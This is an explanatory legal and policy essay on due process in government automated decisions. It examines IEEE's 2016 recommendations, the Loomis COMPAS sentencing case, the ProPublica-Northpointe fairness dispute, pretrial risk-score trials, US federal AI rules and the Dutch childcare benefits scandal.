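# Government Use of AI, Individual Rights and Due Process

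## What IEEE asked of governments in 2016, and what due process means

Governments use computer systems to help decide who receives a benefit, who must pay one back, which claims an inspector opens and how long a convicted person spends in prison. Such a decision counts as automated if the system makes or largely settles it, using either fixed rules or a trained model. Before a government takes away a person's liberty, money or another protected interest, it owes that person due process. At a minimum this means notice (telling the person that it is making a decision, and on what grounds, early enough for them to respond) and a chance to contest the decision. Judges developed these duties for human officials, who can usually explain what they did. With a computer system, it is often unclear who could explain the decision, or whether anyone could.

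*Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), contains an early set of proposals on government use of AI. IEEE is the world's largest technical professional organisation, with more than 400,000 members. Its committees, which drew on over a hundred specialists, published version 1 as a discussion draft on 13 December 2016 and took comments until 6 March 2017. According to IEEE, the public sent in more than two hundred pages of comments. The committees called their proposals "candidate recommendations", and governments were not bound by them.

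### The four recommendations

One of the four issues in the draft's Law section was how to ensure that AI is transparent and respects individual rights, given that local, national and international authorities were already using it in ways that impinge on those rights. The Law committee started from existing law, which requires transparency, participation and accuracy when governments make decisions. It worried about how anyone could guarantee these once an algorithm makes important decisions about individuals. It recommended the following.

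1. Governments should not use an AI system that cannot account for the law and facts behind a decision or a risk score (a number that ranks a person by the estimated chance of an event, such as a new offence or an incorrect claim). They should not establish fraud, for example, by statistical analysis alone. They must require "common sense" of the system and an ability to explain its reasoning. Courts should be able to review every decision of a state authority, with or without AI, and no AI system should itself decide a court case, given what such systems could do at the time. The parties, their lawyers and the courts must have access to all data and information that a government's system uses or generates.
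2. Designers should treat transparency and accountability as primary objectives. Overseers must be able to inspect the system's logic and rules, "if possible". Where they cannot, the government must find other ways to uphold transparency, and the system should undergo risk assessment and rigorous testing.
3. People should have a forum in which to argue extenuating circumstances that the system may not appreciate, in other words an appeal to a human. Agencies should also not automate a policy that has skipped rulemaking, the procedure by which American agencies adopt general rules, usually after public comment.
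4. Automated systems should generate audit trails. These should record the facts and law behind each decision, the people who entered and assessed the facts, and the rule that the system applied at every small step.

This is a demanding list. In the issue just before it, the same committee conceded that AI systems could not yet always show the process that led to their actions. Together, that concession and the first recommendation amount to advising governments not to use a good deal of machine learning until the technology improved.

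The first two recommendations are hard to reconcile. The first would give a defendant or claimant all the information that the system uses, while under the second even the system's overseers may have to do without its logic. If "data and information" covers only the inputs and outputs, and not the method that connects them, a woman could know that her score is 8 and which answers produced it, but still be unable to tell whether 8 is right. The committee also did not explain what makes disclosure impossible. It might have meant a model whose workings nobody can put into words, or a vendor who wants to keep a formula secret. The sounder reading is that the second recommendation is advice on supervising a system in general, and the first is a condition for using the system against a particular person. A vendor's lawyer would argue the opposite, and the wording does not clearly rule that out.

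The committee named no real case in this issue. It did not mention State v. Loomis, decided five months earlier, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a sentencing judge consider a secret risk score. It also did not mention the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority scored applications by risk, or Australia's Robodebt, which claimed back welfare payments on the basis of averaged income. All three can still be used to test its recommendations.

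### Notice, a hearing, reasons and a neutral decider

In the United States, due process rests on the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which forbid government to take life, liberty or property without it. Property includes benefits granted by statute, such as Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. According to Danielle Citron's 2008 law review article *Technological Due Process*, courts have interpreted due process to require notice that lets people know what the agency has to decide, what evidence it holds and how it will reach its conclusion. Automated systems have failed to meet even the basic requirement of advance notice. For example, the Federal Parent Locator Service, which matches databases to find parents who owe child support, has named the wrong people, and some of them received no notice before they lost part of their wages.

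Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) set out the fullest form of the hearing. The Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must hold a hearing before it stops a recipient's payments, because a person with no other income cannot wait out an appeal. The recipient may present evidence and cross-examine adverse witnesses. The decision-maker must be impartial and give reasons.

Six years later, in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Court declined to extend this rule to disability benefits, holding that a full hearing after the cut-off was enough. It also set the test that American courts have used since. Courts weigh the value of what the person stands to lose, how much an additional procedure would reduce the risk of error, and the government's interests, including the cost of that procedure.

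Take an invented cut-off. A state pays a woman $250 a month in food assistance. Its program counts one of her wages twice and stops the payment, and she needs four months to win it back, so the mistake costs her $1,000. Must an official telephone her before the payment stops? Suppose the program is wrong in 10 of every 100 cut-offs, and a call would catch 8 of those errors. The call then prevents an average loss of $80 per case (0.08 × $1,000). If it costs the state $30, the balance favours the call. In general the state owes the extra step when

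*reduction in the risk of error × value at stake > cost of the step*.

No court does the sum this literally, and hunger is worth more than the missing dollars, but this is roughly how the factors interact.

Citron argues that the test gives the wrong result when the error is in software. Suppose the woman wants an expert to examine the code, at a cost of $40,000. The request looks absurd when she has only $1,000 at stake. But if the same fault stops payments to 500 people, they lose $500,000 in total, and a programmer has to repair it only once. Courts are used to procedures whose cost recurs in every case. In Goss v. Lopez (1975), for example, the Supreme Court refused full hearings to nine suspended pupils, largely because schools would have had to pay for such hearings in every later suspension. Citron wants courts to count the benefit of a repair across all the cases the program will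 decide. The argument is good, but it depends on the expert finding something to repair, and the court has to rule before anyone knows whether the expert will.

The nearest equivalent to due process in Australian law is procedural fairness, which requires officials to hear a person before deciding against them and to decide without bias. In Europe, Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people who deal with EU institutions the right to be heard, to see their file and to receive reasons for decisions. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent court in civil and criminal matters.

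### What the committee took from Citron

The committee listed Citron's article as a resource, but borrowed more from it than that suggests. The committee's fourth recommendation repeats her proposal for audit trails almost word for word, including the term "mini-decision". The opening of the second recommendation and the rule against automating informal policy also come from her.

Citron's argument explains why that last rule belongs in a list about individual rights. American law treats a decision about one person differently from a rule for everyone. In Londoner v. Denver (1908), the Supreme Court gave property owners a hearing on a tax that depended on their particular circumstances. In Bi-Metallic v. State Board of Equalization (1915), it refused one on an across-the-board tax because not everybody can have a direct voice in a general rule. Public participation in rulemaking later became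 the substitute. She argues that a program decides individual cases and also makes general rules, because programmers change rules when they translate them into code, but has the safeguards of neither process.

Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers built more than nine hundred incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer based on income and asset limits that no law authorised. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. Because it kept no audit trail, people who lost a benefit could not easily find out whether the cause was incorrect information about them or an incorrect rule.

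The committee strengthened one of Citron's recommendations and weakened others. She suggested that agencies "might consider" leaving informal policy out of their software, and the committee said they "should not" include it. Citron wanted vendors to publish their source code, with exceptions for matters such as public safety, whereas the committee wanted overseers to see the logic if possible. She wanted agencies to test every system before launch, during its introduction and after each change of policy, but the draft seems to require testing only where the logic is closed. She also opposed automating any policy that lets people plead circumstances that software cannot anticipate. The committee accepted automation in such cases with a human appeal afterwards, which is a poor substitute for people who, like the claimants in Goldberg, need the money right away.

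Automation bias also weakens the appeal. Citron reports that people tend to presume a computer is right, and she proposed training hearing officers about this bias and making them explain in detail why they relied on a system's output. The committee left out both measures. Human review is meaningful only if the official has the information and authority to change the outcome and is willing to doubt the machine.

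On one point the committee went beyond her. Its bar on establishing fraud by statistics alone has no counterpart among her proposals.

### Later editions

IEEE released version 2 in December 2017. *Ethical Robot Design v.2* (Dent-Spargo, 2018) reported that the Law section now opened with the question of whether an AI system should have its own legal status, which the first version had not considered. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* of 2019, the first full edition, replaced the issue on government use with a long section on AI in legal systems, based on the principles of effectiveness, competence, accountability and transparency. Its demand for evidence that a system works improves on the 2016 text. But the committee retreated on access. It now considered public access to all information neither necessary nor feasible, and suggested a "public interest steward" who could examine sensitive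 material without passing on the details. It kept the appeal to a human judge "where appropriate". The 2016 text is the stricter standard for a person facing a government decision.

### Fixed rules and trained models

The recommendations cover two kinds of system that go wrong in different ways. In a fixed-rule system, programmers turn each provision into an instruction, such as refusing the benefit if monthly income exceeds a certain limit. Anyone who has the instructions and the facts can redo the calculation by hand. A full audit trail will normally expose a mistake, because either a fact or a rule is wrong. Fixed-rule systems can still be unsafe, as Colorado's was, but a claimant who sees the record can contest the decision in ordinary legal terms.

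Developers train a model on past cases whose outcome they know, such as several thousand benefit claims that inspectors have already checked. A statistical procedure, rather than a legislature, sets the weights that best separate the incorrect claims from the correct ones. The simplest kind of model multiplies each characteristic of a new claim by its weight and adds up the results to produce a risk score. An official who sees a high score learns that the claim resembles earlier incorrect claims, but nothing about what this claimant did.

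A hypothetical example shows why the committee objected to fraud findings based on statistics alone. Of 10,000 claimants, 100 are committing fraud. A model correctly flags 90 of them, but it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 9,900 honest claimants (its false positive rate), or 495 people. About 85 percent of the 585 people flagged have therefore done nothing wrong. The list may be useful for deciding which files an inspector should open, but an agency that treated every flag as a finding of fraud would be wrong in most cases.

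An audit trail is less useful for challenging a risk score than for challenging a fixed rule. It can show which facts went in and which version of the model ran, so someone with a high score can correct a wrong date of birth or a conviction that belongs to somebody else. To dispute the score itself, they would need the weights, the error rates and some evidence that the model works for people like them, all of which the vendor or the agency holds. The Dutch and Wisconsin systems produced risk scores, whereas Robodebt's income averaging was a fixed rule, a division by 26 that any claimant could have checked.

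## State v. Loomis: a secret risk score in a criminal sentence

Eric Loomis could check the facts that went into his risk score, but not how the vendor weighed them. The Wisconsin Supreme Court nevertheless held in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that a judge may consider such a score at sentencing, as long as the judge knows its limitations and has other reasons for the sentence.

### The plea and the sentence

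Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. They charged him with recklessly endangering safety, fleeing a traffic officer, driving a vehicle without its owner's consent and two firearms offences. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to fleeing the officer and driving without consent, which together carried a maximum sentence of seventeen and a half years. The prosecution dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin allows the judge to consider them when sentencing him for the other two.

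The trial judge, Scott Horne, ordered a background report, which included a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS is a commercial risk and needs assessment that Wisconsin's Department of Corrections adopted statewide in 2012. Its maker, Northpointe, designed it to help corrections staff place offenders and plan their treatment. It uses the criminal file and an interview to score the risk of pretrial reoffending, general reoffending and violent reoffending, each shown as a bar on a scale of one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The background report also contained the department's warning that the scores were not meant to decide who goes to prison or for how long.

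The prosecutor asked Horne to use the scores in setting the sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision) and the risk assessment. Horne sentenced Loomis to two years of confinement followed by two of supervision for fleeing the officer, and a further four years of confinement and three of supervision for driving the car. The total was six years of confinement and five of supervision.

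### Three due process claims

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He first argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and could not check the score because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. He relied on Gardner v. Florida (1977), in which the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had used part of a background report that the defence never saw.

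The Wisconsin justices replied that Loomis and Horne had seen the same assessment. It listed 21 questions with their answers, which showed that Loomis had 12 earlier arrests and had gone back into custody from parole at least five times. He could correct any wrong answer or point to other facts that made the score look mistaken.

This distinguishes Gardner, but it does not address the problem Loomis raised. Confirming the 12 arrests would not tell him whether they should give him a risk score of six or nine. It also did not help him that the judge knew no more than he did. Loomis's expert, David Thompson, had testified that the court did not even know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

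Wisconsin had not completed its own study of COMPAS's accuracy, and the evidence from other states was mixed. Researchers in New York had found the general reoffending scale satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 California study found that the general scale met the conventional standard of 0.70, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance, but that the violence scale did not.

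Loomis's second claim was that COMPAS describes groups, but he was entitled to an individual sentence. The justices accepted the premise. According to the Department of Corrections, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The department expected its own staff to disagree with the scores in about 10 percent of cases. But the justices reasoned that a judge who weighs the score with everything else has more information about the individual. The claim would have been stronger if the score had decided the sentence.

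Third, Loomis argued that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state replied that COMPAS only compared each offender with others of the same gender. The two sides could not settle this because the method was secret. The court held that how COMPAS used gender made no difference, because men reoffend more often than women and a tool that did not account for this would misclassify both. It added that Loomis had not proved that Horne relied on gender. This was hard to prove because Horne could not have known how much gender contributed to the bars in front of him.

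### The limits, and why Loomis lost

The court did restrict the use of COMPAS. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A judge may consider them when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but they may not determine that decision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

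It is hard to see how a judge can keep these rules apart. Judges usually imprison people they think are unsafe to supervise in the community, so a score used to answer the permitted question will usually also affect the forbidden one, whether to send someone to prison. Horne mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, which could count as either the permitted or the forbidden use.

The court also required every background report that contains a COMPAS assessment to carry five written cautions:

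- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
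- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Horne had seen none of these cautions when he sentenced Loomis. Loomis still lost, because Horne said at a later hearing that he had used COMPAS only to corroborate what the other factors already suggested, and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned the scores. The justices concluded that Horne had given the scores little or no weight.

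The ruling was unanimous, but two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack worried that the main opinion used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, a judge may consider COMPAS, but relying on it would violate due process. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also objected that her colleagues had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. They had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers, and she wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get."

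Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. The Court sought the federal government's opinion and declined the case in June 2017. Such a refusal sets no precedent, so the federal constitutional question remains open.

### Can a warning cure a secret score?

Under IEEE's first recommendation, the court should have excluded the score because nobody in the courtroom could explain it. The five cautions are closer to the safeguards that the second recommendation accepts for closed systems. But those safeguards include rigorous testing, and Wisconsin let judges keep using COMPAS before anyone had tested it on the state's offenders. The court also never weighed the burden of disclosure against the errors it might have prevented, which Mathews v. Eldridge suggests it should have done.

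Critics doubted that the cautions would change much. An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) argued that judges learn from them that the tool has been criticized but not how strong the criticism is, and that most judges are not equipped to evaluate such a tool. This seems right, because a judge who reads that a score may be biased, but not by how much or in which cases, can only ignore either the score or the warning.

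The court's best argument was that, without a tool, decisions on treatment and supervision had often rested on "a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice". Nobody can inspect a judge's intuition either, but a judge has to give reasons, which a defendant can answer and a higher court can review. The court's argument also works only if judges decide better with a score than without one, and the opinion contains no evidence on whether they do.

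### ProPublica, Northpointe and two kinds of error

The caution about minority offenders refers partly to *Machine Bias*, an investigation that Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published in May 2016. They obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. The opposite error was more common among white defendants, with 47.7 percent of those who reoffended having a low score, compared with 28.0 percent of black defendants who reoffended.

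Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. An official who sees a high score wants to know how likely it is to be right, and the two groups were similar on that measure. Among defendants with medium or high scores, about 63 percent of black defendants and about 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

Both sets of figures can be correct. Take two invented groups of 100 people.

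| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 30 | 12 |
| Wrong flags | 20 | 8 |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 30 of 50 = 60% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups. The tool also catches the same share of reoffenders, 60 percent. Yet a person in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to get a flag as a similar person in group B. The only cause is that reoffending is more common in group A. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

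*false positive rate = [r ÷ (1 − r)] × [(1 − p) ÷ p] × c*

Here *r* is the share of the group who reoffend, *p* is the share of flags that are correct and *c* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool catches. In the example, *p* and *c* are both 0.6. The formula gives a false positive rate of 0.4 when *r* is 0.5, and 0.1 when *r* is 0.2. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot have the same *p*, the same *c* and the same false positive rate for both. In ProPublica's Broward County data, about 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended.

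The arithmetic does not determine which measure should matter to a court. Northpointe's is useful to a judge who wants to know how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica's is useful to a defendant who would not reoffend and wants to know how likely they are to be flagged anyway, and due process is mainly concerned with that person. New charges are also an imperfect record of new crimes. If police arrest people in one group more readily for the same conduct, *r* is too high for that group, and Northpointe's measure is distorted too.

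### What judges do with a score

The best test of how scores affect decisions also took place in Wisconsin, where Dane County ran a randomised trial of a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. This pretrial score estimates whether an arrested person will miss court or commit a new offence if released. It is based on criminal history and age, leaves out race and gender, and comes with a recommendation. Its developers, unlike Northpointe, publish the factors. At the first hearing, court officials called commissioners either released the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or demanded cash bail. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), they saw the score only in even-numbered cases.

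Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the score shifted decisions modestly. Of people who scored five out of six for the risk of a new offence, 45 percent received a signature bond when the commissioner had the score and 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. But new criminal activity occurred in 28 percent of cases with the score and 27 percent without, a difference well within what chance could produce. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

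Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may not have separated risky people from safe ones very well, since people with high and low scores missed court at fairly similar rates. Bail may also have made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 percent of those arrested would misbehave under a lenient decision but not under a stricter one.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used interim data on 1,891 first arrests to test whether seeing the recommendation made commissioners' decisions more accurate. Their decisions matched the recommendation in about 70 percent of cases when they had not seen it and about 76 percent when they had. Seeing it did not improve their error rate. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people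 who would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

The size of the shift depends on the place and the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from the papers without a hearing. These judges were harsher than the tool. In 52.7 percent of all cases without the score, they demanded cash bail when the tool would have recommended release. With the score, this fell to 46.1 percent, but judges still overrode about seven in ten of the recommendations to release. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* also notes that judges often ignore such tools, which have therefore done little to reduce cash bail and detention.

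These results do not carry over directly to Loomis, because bail hearings are brief and a sentencing judge has a much fuller file. They still weaken the court's reasoning in two places. In Dane County the score did not make decisions better than unaided judgement, but it did change some of them, and researchers can detect this only by comparing hundreds of cases. Horne was probably sincere in saying that the score made no difference, but a judge cannot rerun a sentencing without it, so an appeal court should not treat such a statement as proof.

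*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that Dane County commissioners would receive the score in every eligible case from January 2020, four years before the final results.

### American rules in late 2026

Loomis appears to remain the law in Wisconsin. Only the state's supreme court or the US Supreme Court could overturn it, and there is no sign that either has.

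Courts in other states have generally allowed risk scores too. Indiana's supreme court encouraged their use in Malenchik v. State (2010), provided that judges did not treat them as aggravating or mitigating factors or use them to set the length of a sentence. In State v. Headley (2019), the Iowa Supreme Court held that a judge had not erred by considering risk assessments. It did not decide the due process question because the defendant had not raised it at sentencing. A Kansas appeal court was stricter in State v. Walls (2017), holding that a trial judge had violated due process by basing probation conditions on an assessment while showing the defendant only a summary. But Walls had asked for his own questions and answers, which Loomis already had, and none of these rulings gives a defendant the right to see the formula. Several legislatures have gone further than the courts in favour of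 the tools. By 2016, for example, Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider the results.

The main federal rules are in a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), known as M-25-21. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency that uses one must:

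- test it before deployment and monitor it afterwards
- complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews
- train the staff who operate it and ensure suitable human oversight
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
- take feedback from users and the public where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 2026 to comply and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any requirement, for instance if it would seriously impede critical operations, but the agency must publish a summary of the waiver. Systems that only follow rules written by people do not count as AI, so a benefits program like Colorado's would not be covered. The list also does not require agencies to tell people when AI contributed to a decision, so people may have a right to appeal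 without ever learning that it did.

The memo was still in force in late August 2026, when the federal personnel office issued advice on applying it to hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the office considers that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can then strongly influence an outcome without triggering the safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice, by contrast, has held that a score can itself be the decision if others rely heavily on it.

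The memo could not have helped Loomis, because it binds federal executive agencies, not state courts, and creates no rights that a member of the public could enforce. If Wisconsin had adopted the same rules for its own courts, much would have depended on how officials read "principal basis". Under the personnel office's reading, COMPAS would probably have been exempt, because Horne said he used it only to corroborate his own view. Under a stricter reading, the state would have had to test COMPAS before any judge saw a score, and might have learned how well it worked in Wisconsin. Loomis would still not have seen the weights, because the memo allows an agency without access to a vendor's code to test the system from the outside.

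## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Europe's rules

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit claims for risk and pick which ones officials would check. Unlike the Wisconsin judge, who saw a risk score that nobody in the courtroom could explain, these officials did not see the score. They applied a law under which a small mistake could cost a family its entire benefit. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

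Parents who work or study can claim part of the cost of registered childcare from the state. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the state pays up to 96 percent for low-income families and about a third for high earners. The tax authority pays in advance, using the parents' estimate of their income, and calculates the final amount later. A pay rise or a change in childcare hours can therefore leave a family in debt. Michiel van Nispen (2024), who chaired a parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy, criticised lawmakers for placing this risk on families without a hardship clause that would have let officials depart from the rules.

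### How the model picked claims

The tax authority used its risk classification model for both childcare and housing benefit from April 2013 to November 2019. Each month, just before payment, the model scored new claims and changes to existing ones. The finance ministry explained the method to parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021).

Staff first chose possible indicators, which for childcare included income, benefit debts, number of children, having a partner, the type of childcare and its distance from home. They then trained the model on thousands of past claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Training might show, for instance, that errors were more common when the daycare centre was over 10 kilometres away. A small parental contribution to the cost often counted heavily towards the score.

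Scores ran from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.05, and more than 90 percent of claims scored below 0.2. Officials received the highest-scoring claims, and the number they received depended on how many staff were available. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, put the number of claims at 100 a month in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020).

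Staff later retrained the model on claims it had selected and on some they had picked at random. Using claims the model selected can distort what it learns, because officials find errors only in the claims they check. The labels were also doubtful, since officials could treat a claim as incorrect if a document was missing. The model therefore probably learned in part to find people who struggled with paperwork.

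One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff included it because they believed that foreign applicants made more mistakes, and because of the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Not being Dutch raised an applicant's score, but never enough on its own to trigger a check. Dutch citizens with a second nationality counted as Dutch. The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator in 2013 and, after an explanation, concluded that the rules were not designed to discriminate but could have that effect. The tax authority removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

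Another indicator measured how long an applicant had held a Dutch citizen service number. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) acknowledged that this indicator could be linked to nationality, since its stated purpose was to determine how long someone had been in the country. Such an indicator is called a proxy, and it would still have carried information about nationality if the citizenship question had been deleted.

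The official who received a claim checked it against the law and asked the parent for documents if something looked wrong. The official could not see the score, which at least kept them from deferring to it. But they knew the system had picked the claim, and they could not tell the parent why.

Accounts differ on what happened to payments in the meantime. Amnesty International writes that benefits were suspended for those selected. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, new applicants waited, sometimes for months, while existing recipients kept their old payment and waited only for any increase they had requested. The ministry's account is more precise, but it comes from the department responsible for the model.

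### One family's debt

Chermaine Leysner was a social work student with three children under six when the tax authority wrote to her in 2012. She told Politico ten years later that it wanted her to repay the childcare benefit she had received since 2008, which came to more than €100,000. She assumed it was a mistake. The dispute took nine years, during which she suffered from depression and burnout and separated from the children's father.

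The letter came before the tax authority had started using the model, so the model cannot have caused her debt. Parents whom the model did select faced the same recovery rules. In a 2019 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the MP Pieter Omtzigt said that parents typically learned by letter that their benefit would stop, got no reason from the telephone helpline, and months later had to send in evidence without knowing which documents the officials wanted.

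A hypothetical example shows how the debts grew so large. A mother has childcare costs of €10,000. The state pays €9,600 and she owes the remaining €400, but she can document only €300 of it. Under a proportional rule, she would receive 96 percent of the €9,900 she can account for and repay €96. Under the rule the tax authority applied, she would have to repay all €9,600.

If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, the tax authority also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, and refused to let her pay in instalments. IEEE's committee had warned against establishing fraud by statistics alone. This practice was cruder, because the tax authority inferred a parent's intent from the size of her debt, and poorer families had larger debts because they had received more benefit.

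### The model, the group investigations and the law

In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the Dutch benefits office, Dienst Toeslagen, tried to isolate the model's effect. The model had selected almost 93,000 claims, of which about 26,000 were for childcare. Officials reduced or stopped 60 to 70 percent of them. Of the roughly 80,000 people involved, about 5,500 were also recognised victims of the scandal, but this overlap does not show that the model caused the harm to them.

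Staff compared 1,200 of these claims with 1,200 that the office had selected in other ways. They found no sign that officials had treated the model's selections more harshly. Officials had telephoned somewhat more often about them, in 140 cases compared with 83. But both groups fared badly. In the childcare sample, 221 people selected by the model did not answer a request for documents or answered incompletely, and only 71 of them got a reminder. In the comparison group, only 14 of 197 such people got one. When the office sent no reminder, it could go straight to reducing or stopping the benefit.

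Two outside professors checked the study, but the comparison group for housing benefit proved unsuitable. The result for childcare is plausible, but it does not show that the model was unbiased, because the model determined who went through this procedure. The ministry's 2022 analysis found that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among those selected. This was partly because poorer families receive larger benefits, but the ministry conceded that it could not rule out bias.

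It is also unclear how well the model worked. The correction rate was high, at 60 to 70 percent, but a missing document could count as a correction. Judging the model would require comparing that rate with the rate for randomly chosen claims that officials checked in the same way.

The group fraud investigations were separate and more openly discriminatory. From 2013 a team known as CAF looked for organised fraud, often at daycare centres and childminding agencies. Staff searched the benefit records by nationality. Amnesty International reports that after a warning about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, one daycare centre complained that the tax authority had stopped the benefits of half its parents, almost all of foreign origin. The national ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the tax authority had treated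 232 families disproportionately harshly.

The tax authority added the model's risk scores to the files of the team that helped decide whether to open a CAF investigation, although the ministry had earlier told parliament that it had not used the model for this. A later review by the accountancy firm PwC found that sharing the scores in joint investigations had not directly led to benefit cuts.

Most of the financial damage came from the strict reading of the law. The model and CAF determined whom officials looked at, but the all-or-nothing rule turned a €100 gap into a €9,600 debt. If officials had reclaimed only the disputed part, a biased selection would still have been unlawful and humiliating, but far fewer people would have gone bankrupt.

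### The court that upheld all or nothing

Parents could object to a decision and then go to court, but few of those the model selected did. The 93,000 claims led to 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals.

The highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, usually agreed with the tax authority when parents' cases reached it. From 2011 to October 2019 it held that parents who could not prove they had paid all their costs were entitled to nothing. Its rulings also discouraged reform. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) considered softening the policy in late 2012 but kept it after the court ruled against a parent on 19 December, as it later told parliament. A second attempt around the start of 2015 also failed.

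On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position and required the tax authority to take individual circumstances into account. Bart Jan van Ettekoven, the division's president, attributed the delay to the wording of the law and the abuse of benefits at the time. The judges had regarded the law as mandatory, which left them no room to consider whether the result was proportionate. The legal scholar Leonard Besselink disagrees, arguing that the judges approved an interpretation that had no basis in the law and did not follow the legislature at all.

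Besselink's argument is more convincing. Parliament wrote Article 26 of the benefits law unclearly, but the court reversed itself before parliament had added a hardship clause, so the old text must have allowed a milder reading. The Council of State (Raad van State) has since accepted that its judges could and should have changed their strict interpretation earlier.

This is a problem for IEEE's first recommendation, which relied on courts being able to review every decision. Dutch courts could review these decisions, but for eight years they upheld the rule that was ruining people. An explanation of the risk score would not have helped a parent in court either, because her case depended on the missing €100.

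### Findings and compensation

The parliamentary inquiry of December 2020 investigated what ministers knew about the harsh approach to fraud and why it lasted so long. In its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the committee blamed the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax authority, and concluded that parents had not stood a chance for years, according to a summary by Nextens. The cabinet resigned the following month.

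The data protection authority had already found three unlawful uses of nationality data: storing the second nationality of Dutch applicants, using the citizenship indicator in the model, and searching by nationality in fraud investigations. It also found the last two discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Amnesty International called the model racial profiling. The government replied that asking whether someone is Dutch is not the same as using nationality. Amnesty rightly rejected that distinction.

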